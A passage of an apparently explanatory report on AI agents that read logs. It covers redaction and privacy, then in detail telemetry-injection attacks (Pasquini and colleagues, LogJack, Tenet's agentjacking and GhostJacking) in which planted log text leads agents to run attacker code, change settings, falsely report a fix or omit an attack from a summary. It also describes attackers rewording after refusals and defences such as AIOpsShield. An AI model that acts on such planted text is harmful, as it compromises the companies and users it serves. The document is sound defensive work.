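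Even a low miss rate adds up over a long investigation. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 log lines, 50 of which contain one item of personal data each, and redaction has an independent 98% chance of catching each item. On average, 50 × 0.02 = 1 item gets through. The probability of catching all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. The table shows the same calculation with the rates that Aghili and colleagues measured.

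| Share of items that redaction catches | Average number missed out of 50 | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (best pattern for usernames) | 14 | over 99.9% |
| 91.2% (trained model, unfamiliar logs) | 4.4 | 99% |
| 98% (assumed) | 1 | 64% |
| 99.5% (trained model, after 100 local lines) | 0.25 | 22% |

In practice, misses are correlated. The regular expressions in the résumé test missed 100 values, all of them names of referees, which the expressions had no way to recognise. If all 50 items in an investigation come from the same line format, redaction may catch every one or none. At a 98% catch rate, the average is still one miss per investigation, but that could reflect a 2% chance of missing all 50. A team will learn more about this risk by checking one example of each line format than by checking a large random sample, in which the most common formats dominate.

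### Placeholders that keep records linkable

Replacing every name with the same word, such as "redacted", hides who the customer is, but it also hides whether two records concern the same customer, and a diagnosis can depend on that. Consistent placeholders solve this by giving each value its own label, so one customer is "customer 1" wherever the name appears.

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They used synthetic traces from automated data workflows, some with faults such as returning the wrong customer's records. A rule-based program read each trace and proposed a repair, which the researchers applied to check whether the output was correct. A second program tried to identify which customer the request concerned.

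With the original traces, the repair program got the right output in all 210 faulty runs. After redaction with regular expressions, that fell to 140 because the program could no longer compare the requested customer with the owner of the records. The attacking program still identified the right customer in 225 of 240 runs, often from an encoded email address that the redaction missed. With placeholders that stayed consistent within each run, the repair program again got the right output in all 210 runs, and the attacking program identified no customers.

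Xu and colleagues wrote their placeholders for the same forms of identifier that the attacking program searched for. Real logs would probably yield some matches, because placeholders can replace only what the redactor finds. The numbers left in a trace can also identify a customer. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever redaction method the researchers used. In one version, removing seven counters prevented this without reducing the number of repairs.

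In Yashwant and colleagues' system, a full name and the same person's first name get different labels, so an agent might count one customer as two. If a program computes the labels from the values, it should use a secret key. Without one, an attacker could compute the label for each of the about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for matches.

The key should also change for each investigation. When Xu and colleagues kept the same labels throughout a batch of runs, an attacker could reliably tell which traces belonged together. Changing the key prevents an agent from telling whether today's affected customer also had trouble last week, but this seems acceptable for the telescope shop. The agent could see a new label for each customer and the loyalty level in plain text, which is enough to test whether payments fail only for gold customers.

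### Running the model on the company's own machines

A company can avoid sending logs to a provider by running the model itself, and some companies may have little choice but to do so. *Log-Insight* (2026), which describes a diagnosis system at Huawei, explains that confidentiality and customer-data rules prevent the company from publishing its production logs, even after redaction. Sending logs to a provider under contract exposes them less than publishing them would, but a company with such strict rules may well forbid both.

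The usual objection is that models small enough to run locally are less capable. There is little evidence on whether this is true for logs. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), matched or beat closed models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at detecting attacks in the logs of individual machines. A smaller open-weight model did worse.

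*TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested whether two smaller models, run locally on a single graphics processor, could tell if five-line log excerpts were abnormal. The models averaged 0.56 and 0.64 on F1, which combines the share of real anomalies found with the share of alarms that were correct. In a separate run, the cloud model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.57, or 0.70 when its prompt included similar past cases. But half of the excerpts were abnormal, so a program that always answered "abnormal" would score 0.67. These results therefore don't show that either kind of model is good at detecting anomalies, and the benchmark did not score finding root causes.

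Both studies used models that are now old, and neither let an agent choose its own queries. A company considering a local model would learn more by testing it on a few of its own past incidents. It would still need the other protections, because running a model locally doesn't prevent leaks through stored conversations, tickets that too many people can read, or images that carry data to an outsider.

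### Legal duties and contract terms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. Aghili and colleagues note that this includes an IP address if a company can link it to someone. Many production logs therefore fall under the GDPR whether or not an AI agent reads them. The company must limit the data to what its purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary, so it would struggle to justify sending a provider full logs when redacted ones would do.

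Under the GDPR, a provider that handles the logs only on the company's instructions is a "processor", and the company must have a contract with it. The contract must require the provider to follow those instructions, keep the data secure, and delete or return it when the service ends. A provider that trains its models on the logs for its own benefit goes beyond that role and would need a separate legal basis. If the data leaves the EU for a country whose protections the European Commission has not recognised as adequate, the company generally also needs a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses.

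The GDPR still applies to logs with placeholders if the company keeps the key, because the company can still work out who each person is. Placeholders do reduce the harm if the provider has a breach. The provider must tell the company about a breach without undue delay, and the company normally has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk.

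Regulators can also act even when data stays inside the company. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €91 million after the company reported that it had inadvertently stored some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems. The passwords may not have been in logs, but logging readable passwords raises the same problem.

A contract can also shorten how long a provider keeps the agent's inputs, which limits what a later breach can expose. Most of the traces stolen from Cursor's shared storage dated from 2025, so a limit of a few months would probably have removed the bulk of them before the theft. However, a customer can rarely verify that a provider has deleted anything. The contract also does not cover copies in the customer's own systems, so the agent's saved sessions, tickets and query records need deletion dates too, late enough for an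 engineer or a security team to review an incident first.

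## How outsiders get text into the logs an agent reads

The logs that can leak a customer's data also contain text that outsiders wrote. When a request to the telescope shop fails, the shop's programs copy parts of the request into the record of the failure, so anyone who can send a request can probably put a sentence into the telemetry. Doing this on purpose is called telemetry injection, and it requires no password or access to the log store.

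### Why error records repeat the user's input

Logs include untrusted fields, such as the username in a failed login, because engineers need them. If hundreds of requests are for pages that do not exist, an engineer needs the requested addresses, and perhaps the text that identifies the browser, to tell a broken link from a misbehaving program. In an interview on CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Dario Pasquini, a researcher at RSAC Labs, explains that most telemetry records what outside users do, and that developers most want to record errors. Text from a failed request is therefore especially likely to end up in a log.

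Successful requests can also put outsiders' text in the logs. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating intrusions, points out that whoever stores a file in the cloud chooses its name, and that the provider's log records the name exactly. Altering the names would make the log less accurate.

An outsider who sends a request controls only part of the resulting log record. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, show a log line in which an outsider can write anything in the fields for the requested address and the referring page. The outsider has some influence over the IP address but cannot put a sentence there, and the program supplies the time and severity. Most of the line is genuine, which probably makes the planted text more convincing. Metrics have less room for text, but outsiders can still change them, for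 example by sending a burst of requests that fail and raise the error rate.

### How this differs from log forging

Log forging is an older attack that breaks the log's format. For example, an attacker might put a line break in a username, which splits one record into two and makes the invented second record seem to come from the program. Attackers use this to hide their activity or mislead investigators. A program can prevent it by encoding special characters, which keeps the user's text inside its field.

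Pasquini and colleagues note that that remedy does not stop telemetry injection, because the planted text does not have to leave its field. The record is accurate, since somebody did try to log in with that strange username. The problem arises when a language model reads the record and treats the username as an explanation of the error.

### 180 attacks on three test applications

Pasquini and colleagues attacked test installations of a social network, a hotel-booking service and OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop, which ClickHouse adapted for its telescope shop. The attacking program had no special access and no information about the agent. It explored each application's public pages and then sent malformed requests containing the planted text.

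There was nothing wrong with the applications. An alert fired when more than 100 requests failed within a minute, and the attacker sent enough failing requests to trigger it. The attacker therefore created both the incident and the false explanation for it. A correct diagnosis would have been that somebody was sending bad requests.

The planted text gave a plausible cause for the errors and recommended a fix. The researchers tried three harmful fixes: installing software from a source the attacker controls, downgrading a service to a version with a known security flaw, and weakening a security setting. They tested each fix on two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each running on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent, model and fix five times, for a total of 180 trials.

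The attack succeeded in 90% of the trials, meaning that the agent proposed the attacker's fix. The researchers used another language model to judge this and found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

The study counted proposals, so its result also matters for read-only agents, which can still put a harmful fix in a ticket. It did not test how often engineers would carry out such a fix.

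The attack also worked when agents inspected the applications on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. In a smaller test of this setup, the combination of agent and model that had best resisted the attack proposed the attacker's fix in 11 of 15 runs.

### Why a plausible diagnosis worked when orders failed

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary prompt injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They used the social network, GPT-4o and the ReAct agent, which should have been the easiest combination to attack, and none of the phrases worked. In 53.6% of runs, the agent called the text malicious, and in most of the others it ignored it. (These percentages fit 28 runs, although ten phrases tried three times each should give 30.)

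In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini explains the attack in terms of reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the intended job. The example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust, so it drops the dust and collects it again. In this attack, the attacker supplies the shortcut by planting text that offers the cause and fix the agent was asked to find, so the agent can finish without investigating further.

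This also makes the text hard to recognise as an attack. It doesn't tell the agent to disobey anyone, and it resembles a note from a helpful colleague. Commercial and academic injection detectors missed most or all of it.

The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details. In one run, the agent read several metrics and then, at the fifth of six steps, reached the planted text, which blamed the web server. Its report repeated the claim and added the server's exact product name and version, which the attacker had not supplied. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* raises a similar concern, that people will accept an invented finding because the system's other findings are well grounded.

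Linking each claim to the query behind it, as the Kiro team's system does, gives only partial protection. An engineer who followed the link would find a real log line containing the false cause. They would also have to notice which field the text was in and ask who could have written it.

### Why the application mattered most

The success rate was 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel service. It varied almost as much by model, with 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1, but by only a few points across the agent designs and the three fixes.

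In the hotel service, outsiders could affect only the traces, which contained nothing from the sender except the requested web address. Web addresses cannot contain ordinary spaces, so software replaces spaces and some other characters with codes. The planted sentence therefore arrived garbled, and the agents often ignored it.

The shop records a lot of telemetry that outsiders cannot affect, so an agent may finish its work without reading a planted record. Of the five attacks on the shop that failed, four did so because the text was never planted or the agent didn't read it. On average, 100 malicious requests left only five or six planted records in the shop's telemetry, compared with about 75 in the social network's. The attack on the shop still worked 92% of the time, which suggests that a few planted records can be enough.

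This is a problem for the checkout agent in the permission table above, since it would work on a version of the same shop. Narrower access would help only a little, because the agent most needs error records, and those are the most likely to contain planted text.

### Hiding an attack from a security assistant

Planted text can also make an agent leave something out. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, as an assistant that reads security logs. Each test used 200 synthetic log entries, and the researchers planted text in the 120 that recorded attacks. In a real attack of this kind, the request that attempts the break-in would also carry the text that hides it.

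The assistant had no tools and could only give an opinion. When its prompt included no protection, direct orders to ignore its instructions never made it label an attack as harmless, but text that falsely claimed to come from the security team did so 68% of the time.

Summaries were easier to corrupt. When the planted text imitated the structure of the log and added a reassuring verdict, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or accepted the verdict. Few of these summaries labelled the attack harmless outright, so a program that checked only for that label would have missed nearly all of them. This resembles log forging, but the fake structure has to fool only the model, not the software that stores the log.

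A read-only agent is fully exposed to this kind of attack. If an engineer relies on its summary to decide whether to investigate, the attacker may only need to make the agent omit one sentence.

### The same planted text on eight models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models on 32 pieces of text planted in cloud logs, error reports and similar records. Each model saw each text five times, for 160 trials per model. The models had tools for running commands, but the test system intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

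When the prompt allowed the agent to fix problems, the share of trials in which it ran the planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 8.8% and GPT-4o at 52.5%. Disguising the attack helped, as in the study by Pasquini and colleagues. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five attempts, but it obeyed text that posed as a company procedure in all five attempts at another.

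Although Sonnet copied the attacker's command in 0% of trials, it ran other commands that Shah classed as dangerous in 19.4% of them. It ran no such commands when the logs contained no planted text, so the planted text seems to have influenced it. Sonnet also flagged the injection in 71.9% of trials, so noticing something suspicious did not always stop it from acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then ran the rest.

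Llama ran dangerous commands even without an attacker, in 44% of trials with harmless logs, apparently because it treated any fix described in a log as something to carry out. Some of those logs reported incidents that someone had already resolved.

When the prompt told the agent to investigate but not run any fixes, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama ran it in 30%. Shah counted only commands, so an agent that ran nothing may still have repeated the false cause in its report.

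### Public keys that let anyone write to an error log

In these studies, the attacker had to get text into a record that the application or cloud service wrote. The security company Tenet found a more direct method using Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. A website that uses Sentry includes a key in its page code so that visitors' browsers can send in errors. A stranger who copies the key can send error reports but cannot read them. Sentry's documentation describes the key as safe to publish.

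Making the key public was reasonable when only people read the error reports. But anyone with the key can send a fake error and write nearly all of the report, including a section that looks like Sentry's advice on fixing the error. In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), a developer asks a coding agent to look into recent Sentry errors. The agent fetches the fake report through Sentry's MCP server and follows the advice, which runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Tenet calls this "agentjacking".

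Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys and counted more than 100 agents that acted on planted errors. Forkast reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. Shah's instruction not to run any fixes is probably easier to follow, because the agent does not need to recognise which text is hostile.

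Tenet has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells protection for AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the launch of its product the week after the research appeared.

### A blocked request that still reached the agent

On August 9, 2026, at the security conference DEF CON, Tenet presented similar attacks through Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry under the name "GhostJacking". The Cloudflare attack required no key. Cloudflare's firewall filters traffic to websites and, when it blocks a suspicious request, logs parts of it word for word. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how an analyst then asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent reads the planted text, changes the company's settings to send its web traffic to the attacker, and reports the problem as solved.

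In the GhostJacking attack, the firewall worked as intended, and the damage came from an agent that could both read the firewall's log and change the domain's settings. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6.

The Datadog attack also relied on keys that websites publish so that browsers can send in data. Tenet found more than 2,700 of them. It used such a key to plant a fake urgent alert, and Claude Code, again running on Sonnet 4.6, ran the attacker's code in response. SecurityWeek reports that the code stole cloud credentials.

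In the Sentry attack, the planted text passed through two agents. Seer, Sentry's own AI agent for analysing errors, read the fake report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent such as Cursor then received that finding from what looked like a trusted source and ran the code, without needing to see the original log line.

Keeping the write credentials in a separate session would not stop an attack through log text, because a summary passed to that session can repeat the attacker's claim without showing where it came from. A diagnosis should quote the log field that each piece of evidence came from, so that whoever receives it can see that a supposed fix appeared in, say, a browser's User-Agent string.

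Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, according to SC Media. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but this overstates how many are exposed. The figure seems to reflect how many of them use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%), and a company can use either without connecting an agent to it.

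Tenet reported the problems to all three platforms in June. Most of what is known about their response comes from Tenet, which told SC Media that the fixable parts had been fixed before the talk. It called the rest "a design reality the platforms acknowledge cannot be closed at their end". Forkast reports that Sentry responded to the June attack by adding a filter for one particular string but did not fix the underlying cause.

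The position Tenet attributes to the platforms is plausible. Sentry can't reliably tell an invented browser error from a real one, because both come from strangers' computers. Cloudflare could shorten or alter the text of blocked requests, but that would make its log less useful to people investigating those requests.

### Why Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% in one test and 90% in another

The table compares the main results. The rates measure different things, so they do not rank the models.

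| Test | Model | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | GPT-4o | Agent proposed the planted fix | 96% |
| Pasquini and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Agent proposed the planted fix | 84% |
| Pandey and Bhujang, false authority | gpt-4o-mini | Assistant labelled an attack harmless | 68% |
| Shah | GPT-4o | Agent ran the planted command word for word | 52.5% |
| Shah | Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent ran the planted command word for word | 8.8% |
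| Shah | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agent ran the planted command word for word | 0% |
| Tenet's Cloudflare attack, in SC Media | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attack on the domain's settings worked | 90% |

Chance cannot explain the gap between the two Sonnet results. Shah had no successes in 160 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0 to 2.3%. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet as saying the attack worked "9 times out of 10". Even if Tenet made only ten attempts, the interval would start at about 55%.

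Shah used a simple agent and counted only exact copies of the planted command, while Tenet attacked a commercial coding agent with a particular set of tools. The most important difference may be how each attacker chose the wording. Shah wrote a fixed set of texts and tried them on every model. Tenet says it also had one AI agent develop an attack on another, and that each refusal revealed wording the target would accept. Noma's researchers likewise got GrafanaGhost to work by rewording their attempts after the model refused.

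If that is the reason, a low score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against an attacker who can keep trying. The attacker doesn't need to see the target's refusals, because anyone can practise on their own copy of a commercial agent.

All the models in these tests have since been replaced. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and gpt-4o-mini are several generations old, and even Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are behind the best models of late 2026. There is some sign of progress, since GPT-4.1 resisted better than GPT-4o and both Claude models did much better than GPT-4o in Shah's test. But these rates should not be taken as evidence that a current agent is either safe or vulnerable. A company that wants to know how its own agent behaves has to test it with its own tools and logs, and the test should include someone who rewrites the planted text after each failed attack.

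### Demonstrations and real attacks

Pasquini, Pandey, Shah and their colleagues all ran their experiments on test systems or synthetic data. The August attacks were also controlled laboratory tests, according to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026).

Tenet describes its June work as controlled testing, but it also says it confirmed that agents ran its code at real organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* makes the stronger claim that Tenet compromised several Fortune 500 companies. Tenet's findings are better evidence than a laboratory test that the weakness exists in practice, though researchers, not criminals, sent the fake errors.

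This kind of attack is hard to notice, so a lack of known criminal cases would not be very reassuring. The agent uses permissions it has been given, and Tenet told SiliconANGLE that traditional security tools missed its attacks for that reason. A company that records only its agent's actions would see an authorised change to a setting, but it would also need a record of the text the agent had read to find out why the agent made the change.

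## Cleaning telemetry and limiting the harm a misled agent can do

A company can remove outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it, and can limit what the agent is able to do afterwards in case some gets through. Removal is more practical for telemetry than for most of what agents read. An agent can usually diagnose a failure without knowing the exact username in a failed login, whereas it can't answer questions about a web page without the words on that page.

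### How AIOpsShield finds untrusted fields

Pasquini and colleagues released such a defence, AIOpsShield, along with their attack. Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, present it as extending to logs the old web security rule of cleaning any input that a stranger controls.

The setup takes place before the agent goes into service and has four steps:

1. A crawler lists the application's public pages and interfaces, and engineers add any that it missed.
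2. Another program sends a unique marker string through the inputs it finds there, such as form fields, cookies and request headers. It also requests pages that do not exist, to cause errors.
3. AIOpsShield collects the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker. If the marker turns up in a field, an outsider can write to that field.
4. A language model writes a template for each kind of record that contains the marker. The template splits the record into labelled parts, and AIOpsShield marks the parts that held the marker as untrusted.

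A template that recognised only the marker would miss any other text an outsider might write. The model therefore receives five versions of each record, each with different random characters in place of the marker. A program then checks the template and sends it back for correction if the check fails. Pasquini and colleagues still advise engineers to check the templates by hand. No outsider's text reaches the model during setup, so an attacker cannot influence the templates.

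Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks every record a query returns against the templates and replaces each untrusted value with a placeholder. Repeated values get the same placeholder. The log store keeps the original text, so engineers can still read it.

### A failed login before and after cleaning

Suppose somebody tries to log in to the telescope shop with a username that does not exist. The shop might log this record:

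```
2026-11-03 14:17:29 [error] login failed: user "maria_k" is not registered,
client: 203.0.113.7, referrer: "https://shop.example/cart"
```

During setup, the marker would have turned up in the username and in the referrer, which is the page the visitor came from. The agent therefore receives this version:

```
2026-11-03 14:17:29 [error] login failed: user "User#12" is not registered,
client: 203.0.113.7, referrer: "Referrer_url#16"
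```

The agent can still see what failed, when and why. If "User#12" appears in 400 failed logins, it can also see that they all used the same name. If the visitor had typed a false diagnosis instead of a name, the agent would have seen only a similar placeholder in the username field.

AIOpsShield keeps the IP address because a visitor cannot write a sentence there. The address may still be personal data, so AIOpsShield does not replace redaction. Its placeholders stay the same from one investigation to the next. This lets the agent compare today's failures with last week's, but it weakens privacy, as Xu and colleagues found when they kept labels constant across runs.

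### What the tests measured

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel-booking service and 132 for OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, which had succeeded 90% of the time without the defence, and none succeeded.

The setup uses the same crawler and request-sending program as the attack, so this result shows only that AIOpsShield cleans the fields that this program can reach. It does not show how many other fields a different attacker might find. The review *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the defence as effective, but it relies on the original experiment.

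Pasquini and colleagues also measured whether cleaning makes the agent worse at its job. They ran the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on 12 tasks from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that breaks test applications on purpose. The agent attempted each task three times with AIOpsShield and three times without it, and nobody attacked it. Grouped by type of task, the results were:

| Task | Successful runs without AIOpsShield | Successful runs with AIOpsShield |
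|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Locating it | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Identifying the root cause | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Fixing it | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Total | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

One extra failure in 36 runs could easily be chance. But the agent never identified a root cause under either condition, so the test could not have shown whether cleaning makes that harder. The 12 tasks cover only two faults, an unregistered database user and a wrong network port, and neither is related to what a visitor typed. The experiment supports the claim that cleaning does little harm in incidents like these, and a company should repeat it with a current model and its own past incidents.

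### Fields and sources that cleaning can miss

AIOpsShield protects only the fields that the marker reached. In the published version, the program that sends the marker varies only the top-level fields of structured data and the headers that the crawler's browser had used. Engineers should add nested fields and other headers. If the agent reads cloud logs, they also need to send the marker through the storage service. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* lists file names, prefixes and other parameters of storage requests as text that the requester supplies.

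Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage, because the defender can read the source code and the attacker usually cannot. This argument is good for a company's own code but weaker for software it bought or downloaded, because the company may know no more than an attacker about how that software logs data. The attacker also needs to find only one field that everyone overlooked.

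New code causes the same problem over time. If a developer adds a log line that includes a customer's delivery note, no template matches it, and AIOpsShield passes the line to the agent unchanged. Running the marker test on a staging copy before each release would catch many such changes. A stricter design would withhold every record that matches no known template, but the agent would then miss unfamiliar error messages, which are often the best clues in an incident. As a reasonable compromise, the agent could report that it has skipped unfamiliar records, and an engineer could read them.

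Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning may be incomplete for records with no regular structure to put in a template. Sentry's error reports do have a structure, but anyone with the public key can write nearly all of their content, so replacing the untrusted parts would leave little information for diagnosis.

Agents also read tickets, runbooks, code and other agents' findings. AIOpsShield does not protect against an attacker who can change those sources or install a malicious tool.

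Cleaning also doesn't remove the errors that an attacker causes. Someone who sends a burst of bad requests can still set off an alert, and the agent still has to work out that nothing is broken. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, proposes checking whether metrics, traces and logs are consistent with each other. A program scores how much they disagree and compares the score with a limit set using clean data. The survey cautions that the sources may agree and all be wrong. They would probably agree in this attack, because the failed requests are real and can show up in all three.

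Counting errors by sender may help more. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for a single source behind a disproportionate share of the results, such as 90% of a tool's failures. This check takes little effort and points to the correct diagnosis in simple cases, though an attacker can evade it by spreading requests over many addresses.

### Incidents caused by what a user entered

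Some software fails because of the user's input. For example, a checkout might crash whenever a surname contains an apostrophe. With AIOpsShield, the agent would see that the orders of User#31, User#58 and User#90 failed, but not that all three surnames contain an apostrophe.

Stable placeholders are enough when one value causes all the failures. If every failed order contains the same discount code, the agent can report that "Code#7" is in all of them, and an engineer can look up the code in the original log. This also works for a broken link that produces hundreds of errors. In SigNoz's example, the loyalty level would probably stay readable, because a shop normally sets that value itself.

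The hard cases are those where the values differ and share only some property. A program could add a few computed facts to each placeholder, such as the length of the text and whether it contains punctuation. An outsider could influence those facts but could not use them to write a sentence. If those facts aren't enough, the agent should say that the original input may matter and leave that part of the investigation to a person.

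### Filters that look for hostile text

Instead of cleaning every untrusted field, a filter can block only text that looks like an attack. General injection detectors did not reliably catch telemetry injection in tests by Pasquini and colleagues. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted text, and the research system DataSentinel flagged 15%.

A newer evaluation has a much better headline figure. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, put a filter around a model that reads security alerts and tested it on 200 hostile texts placed in log lines and 1,000 harmless lines. The model alone recognised 25.0% of the hostile texts. With the filter, the system recognised 94.5% and raised a false alarm on only one harmless line.

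But the hostile texts came from public collections of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a model do something it should refuse. They were not plausible explanations of a system failure, so the 94.5% figure is not evidence of protection against false diagnoses in a log.

The filter was also slow, because each request that passed it took three model calls instead of one. On the researchers' machine, the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. An investigation of 30 requests would take about seven minutes longer. Koutidis and colleagues tried a smaller model to decide which requests needed the full filter. This cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58.0% of the hostile texts.

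### Measures for an agent that has been misled

Cleaning and filtering can both miss planted text, so an operator also needs measures that limit the harm after such text has misled the agent. How much these measures help depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do.

| Measure | Agent runs an attacker's code | Agent changes a setting through an approved tool | Agent puts a false cause in a ticket |
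|---|---|---|---|
| No outbound connections by default | Usually blocks the download | No effect | No effect |
| Approval of each command | Works if the reviewer refuses | Works if the reviewer refuses | No effect |
| Fixed list of allowed actions | Blocks it | Blocks changes that are not on the list | No effect |
| Monitoring that can stop the agent | May stop it | May stop it | Little effect |

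The last column is the important one for a read-only agent. These measures limit the agent's actions, but its main output is a report, so they matter much more once the session also includes a write tool.

#### Outbound connections

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Tenet advises denying outbound network access by default, which Tenet says is enough to stop both the attacker's download and the data leak. That fits the Datadog and Sentry attacks, in which the agent fetched and ran a malicious package. It would not have stopped the Cloudflare attack, because the agent changed the domain's settings through a Cloudflare connection it was supposed to have. It also would not have stopped GrafanaGhost if the engineer's browser, rather than the agent, made the request to the attacker's server.

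A coding agent's list of exceptions often has to include a public package registry, where an attacker may also be able to publish. An agent that only diagnoses failures can have a much shorter list, perhaps just the telemetry server, the model provider and the ticket system.

The software that enforces the rule can also have flaws. According to SC Media, Tenet found that a malicious document could get data out of Anthropic's Claude Desktop application even with its network sandbox on. Anthropic fixed the flaw before Tenet's talk. It therefore helps to limit what the agent could leak. For example, the setup guide for Apache Magpie, a framework whose agents handle unpublished vulnerability reports, says its restrictions confine the risk of a leak to the project's own files but do not eliminate it.

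#### Approval of each command

Some indirect evidence suggests that approval works. Tenet's attacks through Sentry failed in 15% of controlled tests, and Pinggy, a software vendor, says that in most of those failures the agent asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. Pinggy's account is second-hand, and it doesn't show that a busy engineer would have refused the command.

Approval also needs somebody to be awake, and people tend to approve too readily when requests are constant. It makes sense to require approval only for calls that change something. In the Kiro team's system, an engineer would then review about three calls in every hundred.

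An approval request, like a diagnosis, should quote the log field it is based on. Without the quote, a request to downgrade a database "to fix a compatibility problem" looks reasonable.

#### A fixed list of actions

Koutidis and colleagues restrict the agent more tightly. Their model chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking an IP address or stopping a process, and supplies the target, but it cannot write commands. An ordinary program checks that the target has the right form, builds the command from a template and checks the result again.

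In a live test with 54 alerts, the agent proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block the attacker's address, including one for an alert that contained planted text. One named an invalid process, which the program would have rejected. The other four were proposals to block an address when the expected response was to disable a user account. The system held all 41 for a person's approval and carried out none of them, so the test did not measure the effects of the agent's actions.

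Koutidis and colleagues count the four wrong choices as contained because blocking an address is on the list. That seems generous, since a valid address can belong to a company's payment provider, and blocking it would stop every sale. A fixed list keeps the agent from running arbitrary code, but each action on it still needs its own limits, such as a list of addresses that the agent may never block.

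#### No action on a tool's output alone

Tenet also advises companies never to let an agent run commands based on a tool's output. Telling the model to follow this rule is weak protection, since the agents in Tenet's June tests did not follow a similar instruction.

A program outside the model can enforce a narrower version. *PocketAgents* (2026), a paper on a library of defensive agents, describes a planned check that an action's target appears in the telemetry the agent's queries returned. This would stop an agent from acting on a target it had invented, but it would not stop telemetry injection, because a planted name does appear in the telemetry. The check would be stronger if it accepted only targets from fields that outsiders cannot write, and AIOpsShield's setup already produces the information needed to identify those fields.

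#### Monitoring and records

Tenet told SC Media that "the real fix is behavioral runtime control at the agent", with a kill switch, and that sandboxes and better prompts are not enough. Tenet sells this kind of control, so its ranking of the options may be biased. The Claude Desktop flaw supports its point about sandboxes. However, a runtime monitor has to recognise a harmful action among permitted ones, which is also difficult.

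Monitoring is easiest when the agent's job is narrow. An agent investigating failed checkouts has no reason to change where the shop's email goes, so a simple rule can block that change. If an agent's job includes changing service settings, the monitor has to judge whether each change makes sense, much as a human reviewer would.

After an attack, investigators also need to know what the agent read. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that keeping the full text of long sessions is expensive. It recommends storing identifiers, labels, hashes (short codes computed from the text) and pointers to the originals instead. Investigators can use a hash to check that a log line has not changed, but they cannot recover the line from it, so the log store has to keep the originals until any investigation is over.

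#### Agent-jackstop

Tenet released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that combines several of these measures for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code. It denies outbound connections by default, requires a person to approve any command, and stops any program the agent launches from reading credentials. It also instructs the agent to treat tool output as untrusted.

The instruction is probably the least dependable restriction, because the others do not rely on the model's judgement. Together, the restrictions suit a developer at a keyboard better than an agent started by an alarm, because an unattended agent would wait for approval at its first command. A company could instead approve a fixed set of read queries in advance and keep the network and credential limits.

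### Who should fix the problem

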